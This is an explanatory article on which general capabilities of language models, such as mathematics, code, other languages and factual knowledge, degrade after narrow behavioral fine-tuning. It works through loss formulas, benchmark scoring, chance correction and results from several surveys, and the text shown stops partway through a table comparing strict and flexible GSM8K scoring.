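# Which general capabilities degrade most when language models are fine-tuned for a narrow behavior

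## What is narrow fine-tuning, and what counts as a lost capability?

Narrow behavioral fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on data meant to change one behavior, such as its tone, persona, refusals, or answer format. Developers use it to give a general chat model the voice of a brand or a companion, or to make it return answers that other software can read. The same training can unintentionally lower the model's performance on other tasks, such as solving equations or answering in Thai. Such a drop counts as a lost capability whether the model no longer has the skill or merely no longer shows it.

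A common claim is that mathematics, code, other languages and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) degrade more than the broad factual knowledge that developers usually check. Testing this takes care because the usual tests of knowledge and mathematics differ in more than their subject.

### How training changes a finished model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model that answers questions and follows instructions. *Controllable AI* (2026) says that a model gains nearly all of its general capability in the first stage, and that the supervised part of post-training elicits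 and formats what is already there. If this is right, later fine-tuning mostly changes how abilities appear in the model's output, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost an ability.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^*$, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

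$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The weight updates therefore come mainly from places where the example differs from what the model would have written. The formula has no term for other tasks, so an update that makes the example answers more likely lowers the sum even if it ruins the model's ability to do long division.

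Tone fits this scheme awkwardly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists tone and politeness among the properties that are hard to specify as a single correct response, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on such pairs:

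$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the other is $y_l$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The terms $g_w$ and $g_l$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of each answer above its value in that copy. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with the largest changes for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an objective that penalizes departure from the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Plain SFT has no such penalty,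 but DPO's applies only to prompts in the training set, so it offers no direct guarantee for a mathematics problem outside that set.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes a common variant, GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, with the result divided by the spread of the group's rewards. A penalty again discourages drift from a reference model. Because the model generates its own training text, RL involves less distribution shift than SFT, meaning that the training text is closer to what the model would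 produce itself. Researchers disagree about whether this protects other skills.

Zhang and colleagues post-trained an open 7-billion-parameter model using 2.15 million question-and-answer examples for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for RL. A narrow behavioral dataset can be a thousand times smaller.

All of these methods can update the weights in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training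 begins. Although LoRA trains few numbers, they can affect the layer's output on any input, because every input passes through $W_0 + BA$. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much less a model forgets with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

### One case: a warmer tone

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used 1,617 of users' conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They sampled equally from refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other conversations to avoid biasing the models toward one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting prompt. The prompt instructed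 GPT-4o to write like a close and supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we", and to leave facts, code blocks and equations unchanged.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten conversations. They trained the four open-weight models with rank-8 LoRA, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which updates all weights. Two passes through the data were enough to make the outputs much warmer.

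The training was meant to change only the model's style, but the model may also have learned to write less, and so to skip steps in a calculation. It may state guesses more confidently or agree with a user who is wrong. It may also handle requests in Bengali less well, which no one could have predicted from reading the training conversations. The warm models did make more factual errors, although most of them scored about as well as before on two standard tests.

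Even a clear drop in a capability doesn't show that the target behavior caused it, since any fine-tuning on those conversations might have had the same effect. To identify the cause, researchers need a neutral control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the target behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues came close to this with a second set of replies in a cold, concise style. But coldness is also a style, so this control isn't neutral, and they acknowledge that the two sets may differ in more than warmth.

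### The tests, and how a model answers them

Researchers look for side effects with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Ten of them recur in this literature.

| Test | What it covers | How the model answers | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Chooses among four options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with more reasoning | Chooses among up to ten options | About 10% |
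| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Chooses among four options | 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Writes a solution ending in a number | Near zero |
| MATH | School competition problems | Writes a solution ending in an expression | Near zero |
| AIME | A US invitational mathematics exam | Writes a solution ending in a whole number from 0 to 999 | About 0.1% |
| MGSM | GSM8K problems translated into ten languages | Writes a solution ending in a number | Near zero |
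| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions | Writes code, which must pass tests | Near zero |
| MBPP | About 1,000 basic Python tasks | Writes code, which must pass tests | Near zero |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | Writes a free reply | No fixed rate |

The labels on these tests are imprecise. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracking what post-training damages, groups MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP under "parametric knowledge and skills" but puts MATH under reasoning. A drop in its "knowledge" score may therefore be a drop in arithmetic or programming.

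The form of the answer matters as much as the subject. Under option scoring, the model writes nothing. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each of the given answers and takes the most probable as its choice. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) uses this method with the average probability per token. Under generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply, and a program or a judge decides whether it is right.

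Researchers can run multiple-choice tests in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues had their models write replies to MMLU questions and used pattern matching to find the chosen option. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had models write out their reasoning before giving an option in a fixed format.

A written answer can go wrong in many more ways than a choice among options. A mistake in one step of a solution can spoil the result, and a reply in an unexpected format can score zero even if it contains the right answer. Harmon and colleagues saw this formatting problem in models with extra training on code. A model might answer a question about a US president and then continue into a block of code, so the scoring program struggled to find the answer. That counts as a capability loss under the definition used here, but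 it is hardly evidence that the model has forgotten the presidents. When a study compares MMLU under option scoring with GSM8K under generated-answer scoring, the tests differ in answer format as well as subject, and readers cannot separate the two effects from the scores alone.

### How to state the size of a fall

The simplest measure is the percentage-point change, the score before fine-tuning minus the score after. Joshi et al. and Ibrahim et al. mostly use this measure. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) and Thede et al. use relative change, which divides the drop by the starting score. The two are easy to confuse because authors write both with a percent sign.

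Neither allows for guessing. A model that has lost everything MMLU measures should still score about 25% by guessing, so it can lose only the part of its score above 25%. The chance-corrected score subtracts the guessing rate from the accuracy before and after fine-tuning, then divides the second result by the first. Suppose MMLU falls from 70% to 62% and GSM8K from 80% to 66%.

| | Before | After | Fall in points | Relative fall | Chance-corrected fall |
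|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (25% guessing rate) | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% | 18% |
| GSM8K (no guessing) | 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For MMLU the last figure is $1 - (62-25)/(70-25)$, or 8 points lost out of 45. In raw points, mathematics seems to have declined almost twice as much as knowledge, but after correcting for guessing the two losses are practically equal. Raw points therefore exaggerate the contrast behind the common claim, as do relative changes to a lesser degree. The distortion grows as the starting score nears the guessing rate, so it is worst for small models. A model that drops from 40 to 35 on MMLU has lost 5 points, or 12.5% in relative terms, but a third of its score above chance.

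The correction makes a crude assumption: on each question, the model either can identify the correct answer or picks one of the options at random, with equal probability. Harmon and colleagues, who use a similar correction, state this assumption openly. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so on some questions their expected score from guessing is above 25%. A model that writes its answers can also score below 25% if it fails to give a readable option. The corrected figure is best treated as a fairer basis for comparison than raw points, not as a measurement of knowledge.

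Averages can also hide losses. If fine-tuning makes a tenth of a model's right answers wrong and corrects an equal number of wrong ones, the average score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore measure item-level forgetting, the share of questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. Guessing inflates this share. A model that guesses at random both times will appear to forget 25% of two-option questions, so the researchers subtract the forgetting expected from chance alone.

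Results from small tests require caution, whichever measure is used. The two AIME exams from a single year contain 30 questions in total, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 percentage points.

### Behavior, domain and damage

Few experiments change one behavior and then test a wide range of skills. Much of what researchers know about forgetting comes from domain tuning, which aims to make a model better at a subject such as law or medicine. Thede and colleagues trained on 60,000 instruction examples, half of them legal or medical, and on 126,000 preference examples. That is far more data than 1,617 friendly conversations, and the amount alone could explain deeper losses. The difference in subject matter may be less important. When the same researchers replaced the legal data with an equally large general mixture, some abilities fared better and others worse. Domain studies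 are thus a reasonable guide to which skills are at risk, but they are poor at predicting how much a tone or persona change would weaken those skills.

Other researchers damage the weights directly instead of training the model. They delete some weights, round weights to fewer digits or add random noise, and record which abilities fail first. These experiments use no training examples, so the content and style of the data cannot explain the results. This makes them useful for testing whether some skills are fragile in themselves. They cannot show what a behavioral dataset will do, because gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction makes the example answers more likely, rather than at random, and this may or may not damage a fragile skill.

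## Which capabilities fall most when many are tested together?

Two large surveys have ranked capabilities by how far they fall, testing many of them on the same models before and after the same training. Their rankings nearly contradict each other. Thede and colleagues tuned chat models on legal and medical text. Among the skills they tested, performance in other languages fell most, and mathematics and code fell further than factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues compared published models with the earlier versions they came from, and found losses in knowledge and gains in mathematics. Both surveys show which skills are at risk when developers train a model further, but neither includes a model tuned for tone or persona, so applying their results to narrow behavioral tuning is an inference.

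### After tuning on law and medicine

Thede and colleagues trained seven finished chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for one pass over the data at a low learning rate. They then ran their CapTrack suite three times on each model and averaged the results. CapTrack adapts 28 existing benchmarks and sorts them into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. A language model grades 14 of the 52 metrics. Using other graders changed the results by about 1 percentage point, far less than most of the declines reported below.

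The table gives the relative change after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the legal data, averaged within each family. The medical data produced the same broad pattern.

| What the tests measure | Tests | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting an underspecified request | Long prompts with the question cut off | −17.5% | −54.9% | Little change |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | Open-ended chat prompts | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
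| Length of answers | Open-ended chat prompts | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Other languages | MGSM and reading questions from XTREME | −29.4% | Little change | Large fall |
| Coverage of the expected content | Open questions and summaries | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Consistency over several turns | Two-turn and multi-turn dialogues | −16.6% | −10.2% | Small fall |
| Following instructions | IFEval and FollowBench | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
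| Knowledge and skills | MMLU-Pro, PopQA, two mathematics and two coding tests | −4.3% | −11.3% | Little change |
| Contextual comprehension | Questions about a supplied passage | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |

The largest changes were in habits more than skills. Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter and plainer answers after SFT, which Thede and colleagues note some users would prefer. A shorter answer isn't a lost capability under the definition used here, but it can lead to one. The Llama models also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps on hard problems, and their answers to open questions left out more of the reference answers' content. Changes in length also tended to accompany changes in consistency over several turns, so the same shift toward brief replies may explain part of that loss too.

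The 54.9% fall in Gemma is the largest in the survey, but it is one of the weakest pieces of evidence that a model lost an ability. The researchers took prompts of about 4,000 tokens that end in a question and deleted the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. A grader then recorded whether the model attempted a response or refused. After SFT, the smaller Llama and Gemma models refused far more often, but the right reply to such a prompt is unclear. A model that refuses may be less helpful than one that guesses what the user wanted, or it may just be more careful.

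The fall in other languages is easier to interpret, because each question has a right answer. The score combines grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Thai, with questions about passages in six, including Arabic and Hindi. Some of the loss could therefore be in arithmetic, but that is unlikely to explain most of it in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose family showed little change on the English mathematics tests. After legal training, this model's multilingual score fell by 16.4%, a loss that did not show up in its MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores, which rose by 0.4% and 0.7%.

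The "knowledge and skills" row is the most direct evidence on the common claim that mathematics and code are more fragile than knowledge. It averages six tests, and Thede and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to the four that cover mathematics and code. The two factual tests, MMLU-Pro and PopQA, must therefore have fallen less than the average. This comparison also avoids the worst measurement problems of MMLU and GSM8K. Models wrote their answers on all six tests, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, which leaves little room for guessing. When a model failed to give a readable option, a grader compared its reply with the correct answer, so a formatting error didn't automatically count as a loss of knowledge. The survey therefore supports the claim for Llama and Gemma, but it shows no sign of a fall in either knowledge or mathematics for Qwen.

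Contextual comprehension barely changed in any model family, but this may be due as much to the training data as to the skill itself. Half of the training examples were general and included news comprehension and questions whose answers draw on several passages. The legal half included questions about documents, so the models practiced much the same task they were later tested on. The tests also don't measure in-context learning in the usual sense, since they involve finding facts in a passage rather than learning a new task from examples.

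Other capabilities fell less. Llama's reasoning score dropped by 8.2%, mostly because it answered fewer graduate-level questions correctly. When asked for citations, all three model families cited the wrong source more often, and their scores fell by 4.6% to 8.2%. Performance on single tool calls held steady, but it fell on tasks that needed several calls. Preference optimization (DPO) generally did less damage than SFT, but it lowered Llama's score for refusing harmful requests by 7.1%.

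#### Families differ more than sizes

The capabilities that fell most differed across the three model families. Gemma lost mathematics and code but kept its other languages, Qwen did the opposite, and Llama lost some ability in nearly everything. Thede and colleagues suspect that differences in the families' earlier training data explain this, but the developers disclose too little about that data for anyone to check.

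Part of the contrast may also be an artifact of measuring losses relative to the starting score. A 9-point loss is a 10% drop for a model that starts at 90% but a 20% drop for one that starts at 45%. The researchers acknowledge that this makes stronger models look more stable.

Small and medium models lost more mathematics ability than large ones, and smaller models made more errors in naming sources. Losses in code, other languages and most other capabilities showed no consistent trend with model size. The 70- and 80-billion-parameter models were not reliably safer to fine-tune than those with 4 billion. These results don't show how the strongest current models would behave, because those models are much more capable than all seven tested.

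The losses didn't always come with a large improvement, either. SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by nearly 10%. But it raised the two Gemma models' scores by only 1.2% and 1.5%, and it didn't change the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score.

A more recent experiment points to some of the same weaknesses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points, with losses in areas including instruction following and multilingual understanding. This figure is not comparable with the percentages in the table, which are relative to the starting score. Such losses also matter for the task the developer trained the model on. Some of the test questions require the model to solve a mathematics problem while obeying a constraint,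 such as writing only in lowercase, so a model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions still gets them wrong.

### Counting the answers that change

All of these figures come from averages, which can hide the item-level forgetting that Harmon and colleagues measure. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before training and 0 if not, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same after training. For $N$ questions, forgetting $F$ and backward transfer $BT$ are

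$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

$F$ is the share of questions on which a right answer turned wrong, and $BT$ is the share on which a wrong answer turned right. On multiple-choice tests both include lucky guesses. To estimate how many, the researchers use the know-or-guess assumption described earlier, with $k$ options per question. With average accuracy $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the share of questions expected to change by luck is the same in both directions:

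$$F_{\text{chance}} = BT_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-\bar a_{\text{pre}})(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})}{k-1}$$

Subtracting this term from $F$ and $BT$, and setting any negative result to zero, gives the corrected figures.

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training. In between, 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The average shows nothing. Wrong answers make up 30% of the total, and on four-option questions three guesses in four are wrong, so the model must have guessed on 40% of the questions and been lucky on 10%. The formula assumes that these lucky answers turn wrong at the overall error rate after training, which is 30%. That gives a chance term of $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$. So 7% of the questions are really lost, and by the same calculation 7% are really gained. Since the model knew only 60% of the answers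 to begin with, it has lost nearly an eighth of what it knew. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70%, puts corrected forgetting at about 6%. The formula gives 8%.)

The correction treats guesses before and after training as unrelated, but a model is likely to lack the same knowledge both times. If the model in the example guesses afresh on the same 40% of questions, three quarters of its lucky answers will become wrong. Those answers make up 7.5% of all questions, so only 2.5% would be real losses. But models often repeat the same guess, which produces fewer changes.

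INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in the survey, gives a rough idea of the noise. Harmon and colleagues think its training hardly changed it, yet its corrected figures were 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained. Differences of that size mean little, and the noise is probably greater in smaller models.

### From base model to chat model

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks, which they grouped into nine categories. Each pair consists of a published model and its starting point, such as a company's chat model and the base model it was made from. The researchers used these existing models rather than training their own.

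The full tables in Harmon and colleagues' preprint cover nine cases in which a base model became a chat model, eight from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama. In all nine, the "culture" category lost more answers than it gained, and mathematics gained more than it lost. Knowledge had a net loss in eight. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for instance, lost 4.2% of the mathematics questions and gained 19.0%, but lost 16.5% of the culture questions and gained 5.2%. Base models trained on long written reasoning showed the same contrast, often with larger gains. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, lost 1.5% in mathematics and gained 22.5%.

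The item counts also show that an average can hide changes on individual questions. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is a base model that its developers trained further on code. Across all categories, 7.6% of its answers went from right to wrong after this training, and 6.2% went from wrong to right. Its average fell by only 1.4 points, although the result changed on about one question in seven.

The category names are broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about whether statements about sports are plausible and one about recommending films. The evidence that models lose "knowledge" comes from a small and odd selection of tests: two MMLU subjects (miscellaneous questions and global facts), a reading test, and a task that involves counting objects. Most of MMLU's academic subjects are in "liberal arts" and "science and technology", and the Llama model gained in both. The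 researchers also grouped tests partly because they showed similar trends, so some of the contrast between categories comes from the grouping itself.

The gains in mathematics may be partly due to how the models were tested. The preprint's mathematics category contains only multiple-choice questions, most of them from MMLU. Base models answered the MMLU questions without writing out any reasoning, while chat models reasoned first, which could raise the score even if training had taught the model nothing. In five other pairs, both models were base models and took the tests in the same way, and the trained model always lost more mathematics questions than it gained. Even Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which was trained on mathematical text, lost 7.5% of these questions and gained 4.3%. Those five pairs involved a different kind of training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives good reason to doubt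 that the whole gain is real.

### The two rankings side by side

The next table ranks the capabilities in each survey from worst result to best. The left side shows the eight largest falls that Thede and colleagues report for any family after SFT on legal data, excluding answer length, formatting and the requests with no question. The right side shows Harmon and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B as it went from base model to chat model.

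| Rank | Thede and colleagues | Largest relative fall | Harmon and colleagues | Lost | Gained | Net, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other languages | 29.4% (Llama) | Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | −21.4 |
| 2 | Coverage | 18.5% (Gemma) | Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | −9.8 |
| 3 | Consistency over several turns | 16.6% (Llama) | Language | 10.4% | 8.9% | −1.5 |
| 4 | Following instructions | 13.5% (Llama) | Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% | +2.2 |
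| 5 | Knowledge and skills, mainly mathematics and code | 11.3% (Gemma) | Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% | +4.3 |
| 6 | Keeping to an output format | 9.2% (Llama) | Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% | +6.1 |
| 7 | Reasoning | 8.2% (Llama) | Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% | +9.2 |
| 8 | Citing the right source | 8.2% | Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% | +12.0 |

The lists overlap less than they seem to. The first four capabilities on the left have no counterpart on the right. "Language" on the right mostly means wordplay, ambiguous sentences and everyday situations in English, and has little to do with the multilingual tests on the left. The surveys disagree only about knowledge and mathematics.

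Much of that disagreement comes from the starting point. The comparison in the right-hand columns ends with the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which is one of the models Thede and colleagues started from. A base model continues text and often ignores the form of a question, so it may know how to solve a problem and still not produce a usable answer. Instruction tuning lets it show that ability, and Harmon and colleagues credit much of the gain to better instruction following. A finished chat model already has this benefit, so further training has less ability left to reveal and more to damage. Narrow behavioral fine-tuning also starts from a finished model, so the results of Thede and colleagues are the better guide on this point.

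Harmon and colleagues also examined some pairs that started from a finished chat model, and these models did not generally lose knowledge. Five of them were trained on small sets of worked reasoning, much of it mathematical, and all five gained more than they lost in both knowledge and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model in this group lost 5.7% of the knowledge questions and gained 13.1%.

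The results were very different for a model of the same size that had extensive training on reasoning about code. It lost 19.4% of the liberal arts questions and gained only 4.3%. In mathematics it lost 16.6% and gained 10.4%. Answer format explains some of this, since the models trained on code sometimes replied with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. Even so, the contrast suggests that the content of the training data matters as much as the starting point. Skills close to the training data seem to be the safest. Mathematics did well after training on mathematical reasoning, and reading a supplied passage held up in the other survey after training that included such passages.

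The surveys also measure forgetting differently. A relative fall of 11.3% and a net change of −9.8 points are on different scales, so the table can compare only the order of the results, not their size. The surveys disagree about model size too. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forget less. In one family trained on the same small set of reasoning examples, the share of lost answers fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. These comparisons are within a single family, whereas Thede and colleagues looked for a trend across three families that differ in other ways. The choice of measure may also help explain the disagreement, because smaller models probably give less consistent answers from one run to the next, and a count of changed answers includes that inconsistency as forgetting.

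In the two surveys, the datasets closest in size to a tone or persona dataset were the small sets of reasoning examples, and training on them caused modest losses. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model from this group, lost 2.6% of the questions overall and gained 6.2%. But its training examples contain long, careful solutions, which friendly or in-character replies usually don't. If the replies are short, the model may learn to write fewer steps, as the Llama models did after legal training, and its mathematics could get worse even though the dataset is small.

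## How far do mathematics and coding fall?

Training that has nothing to do with mathematics can lower a model's GSM8K score by 10 to 17 percentage points while barely changing its MMLU score. But after some very similar training, mathematics scores fell little, and knowledge scores fell slightly more. Researchers have tested coding less often, and their results range from a loss of half the score to a small gain.

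### Training on one-word answers

If short training answers teach a model to write fewer steps, mathematics scores should fall sharply after training on the shortest possible answers. Three research groups have trained models on single-word or single-number answers, for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and then tested them on both GSM8K and MMLU.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their data contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants, written out as text. In one experiment, for example, a participant sees a big white square, presses R, and learns that R was correct. The model reads the whole session, but the loss counts only the participant's choices, so training never rewards the model for writing a sentence. They used rank-16 LoRA for one pass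 through the data. The table shows how scores changed in eight of their models, in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | Planning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25* | −9 | −4* |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15* | −5 | −7* |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −6 | −5* |
| Qwen3 8B | −17* | +2 | −6* |
| Qwen3 14B | −12* | +2 | −5* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −5* | −4 | −15* |
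| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10* | +1 | −3 |

On average, GSM8K fell by 11 points and MMLU by 3. The three largest models give the clearest support for the common claim because their MMLU scores rose slightly, and correcting for guessing cannot turn a rise into a loss. The small models' results are harder to interpret, since a 9-point drop from 50% on MMLU would be 36% of the score above chance. None of the MMLU changes is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of stability because the experiment must have used a much shorter version of the test. A 9-point fall would easily be significant on the full MMLU, which has thousands of questions.

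The planning tests ask questions such as whether an action is possible in a given situation, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Average scores on these tests fell significantly in six of the eight models, so the damage went beyond problems with numerical answers. Scores on tests of language and everyday reasoning stayed within 2 points on average. Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models have room for both the old skills and the new one, but their results fit this only loosely. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more mathematical ability than the Qwen model half its size, and the largest Llama model lost the most in its family.

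These models were all base models, and 10.7 million choices is far more data than a developer would use to change a model's tone. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, came closer to narrow behavioral fine-tuning. They started from finished models and changed one behavior with 1,988 prompts. Each prompt asks for exactly one random number from a named probability distribution, with no other text. Models are bad at this kind of request. When the researchers repeatedly asked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a weekday, it chose Wednesday 80% of the time. (The "calibration" in the paper's title means matching the requested probabilities, not matching confidence to accuracy.)

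Baldelli and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA to train 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to sample randomly from probability distributions. The soft-target version of the training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. The hard-target version gives it numbers drawn from the distribution, and took about ten times as many weight updates. Both versions made the models much better at random sampling. The clearest decline in both was on the math test GSM8K, where scores fell by 8 to 17 points depending on the version and the scoring. Average scores rose modestly on MMLU and on two tests of everyday reasoning. Each score is an estimate from 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

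The effect varied widely between models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score across all the tests rose from 68.2 to about 72, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 46.3 to 33.2 with soft targets and to 38.9 with hard ones. With soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary documents at least as well after training as before. But that result covers text of all kinds, so it doesn't rule out a narrower effect on digits, which the training taught the models to predict with less certainty.

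#### When mathematics holds up

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) also trained models to answer with a single number, but found little loss. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic human values, such as security and achievement, and had models rate each statement from 1 to 6 for how much it motivates them. To weaken one value, they changed its ratings to 1 and kept the model's own ratings for the other nine. They trained the models with LoRA on about 16,000 survey questions. The figures below are averages over ten versions of each model, one per weakened value.

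The last row comes from *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. It used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory.

| Training | Model | GSM8K | Share of score lost | MMLU | Share lost above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value ratings | Falcon3 7B | 80.4 → 80.3 | 0.2% | 68.1 → 65.9 | 5.2% |
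| Value ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.8 → 75.8 | 2.6% | 68.4 → 67.1 | 3.0% |
| Value ratings | Qwen3 8B | 88.6 → 87.2 | 1.5% | 73.0 → 71.6 | 3.0% |
| FORM programs | Qwen3 8B | 92.0 → 90.5 | 1.6% | 76.5 → 73.9 | 5.0% |

After correction for guessing, knowledge fell further than mathematics in every row. The differences are small, and the FORM experiment used only 200 GSM8K problems, so its 1.5-point fall equals three problems. These results don't establish that knowledge is more fragile than mathematics, but they do count against a general rule that mathematics degrades first.

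Training on random numbers reduced mathematical performance much more than training on ratings did. One likely reason is that most of the ratings were the model's own and so barely changed the weights, whereas the random-number training aimed to change the model's answer to nearly every prompt. Model size may also matter. Nie and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues saw the most damage to reasoning in their smaller models. The scoring also differed. Nie and colleagues accepted a correct final number even when the model ignored the expected format, so many losses due to format would not appear in their results.

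### Wrong answers and misread answers

GSM8K's reference solutions end with four hash marks followed by the final number. Under strict extraction, the scoring program accepts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Under flexible extraction, it usually takes the last number in the reply, whatever surrounds it. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils a shop can sell if it has 14 boxes of 12 and 9 pencils are broken. The right answer is 159, which a fine-tuned model can miss in several ways.

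| What goes wrong | What the model writes | Strict score | Flexible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Works out 14 × 12 as 158, subtracts 9 and gives 149 in the expected form | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shortened reasoning | Gives 168 in the expected form after one step and never subtracts the broken pencils | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unexpected form | Reasons correctly and ends with "so the shop can sell 159" | Wrong | Right |
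| Unexpected form with a later number | Reasons correctly and ends with "159 of the 168 pencils" | Wrong | Wrong |

Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of how much of a fall comes from format. Baldelli and colleagues report both scores, averaged over their 12 models.

| GSM8K scoring | Before | After soft targets | Fall | After hard targets | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 49.4 | 32.1 | 17.3 | 41.4 | 8.0 |
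| Flexible | 64.5 | 52.9 | 11.6 | 55.1 | 9.4 |
| Difference | 15.1 | 20.8 | | 13.7 | |

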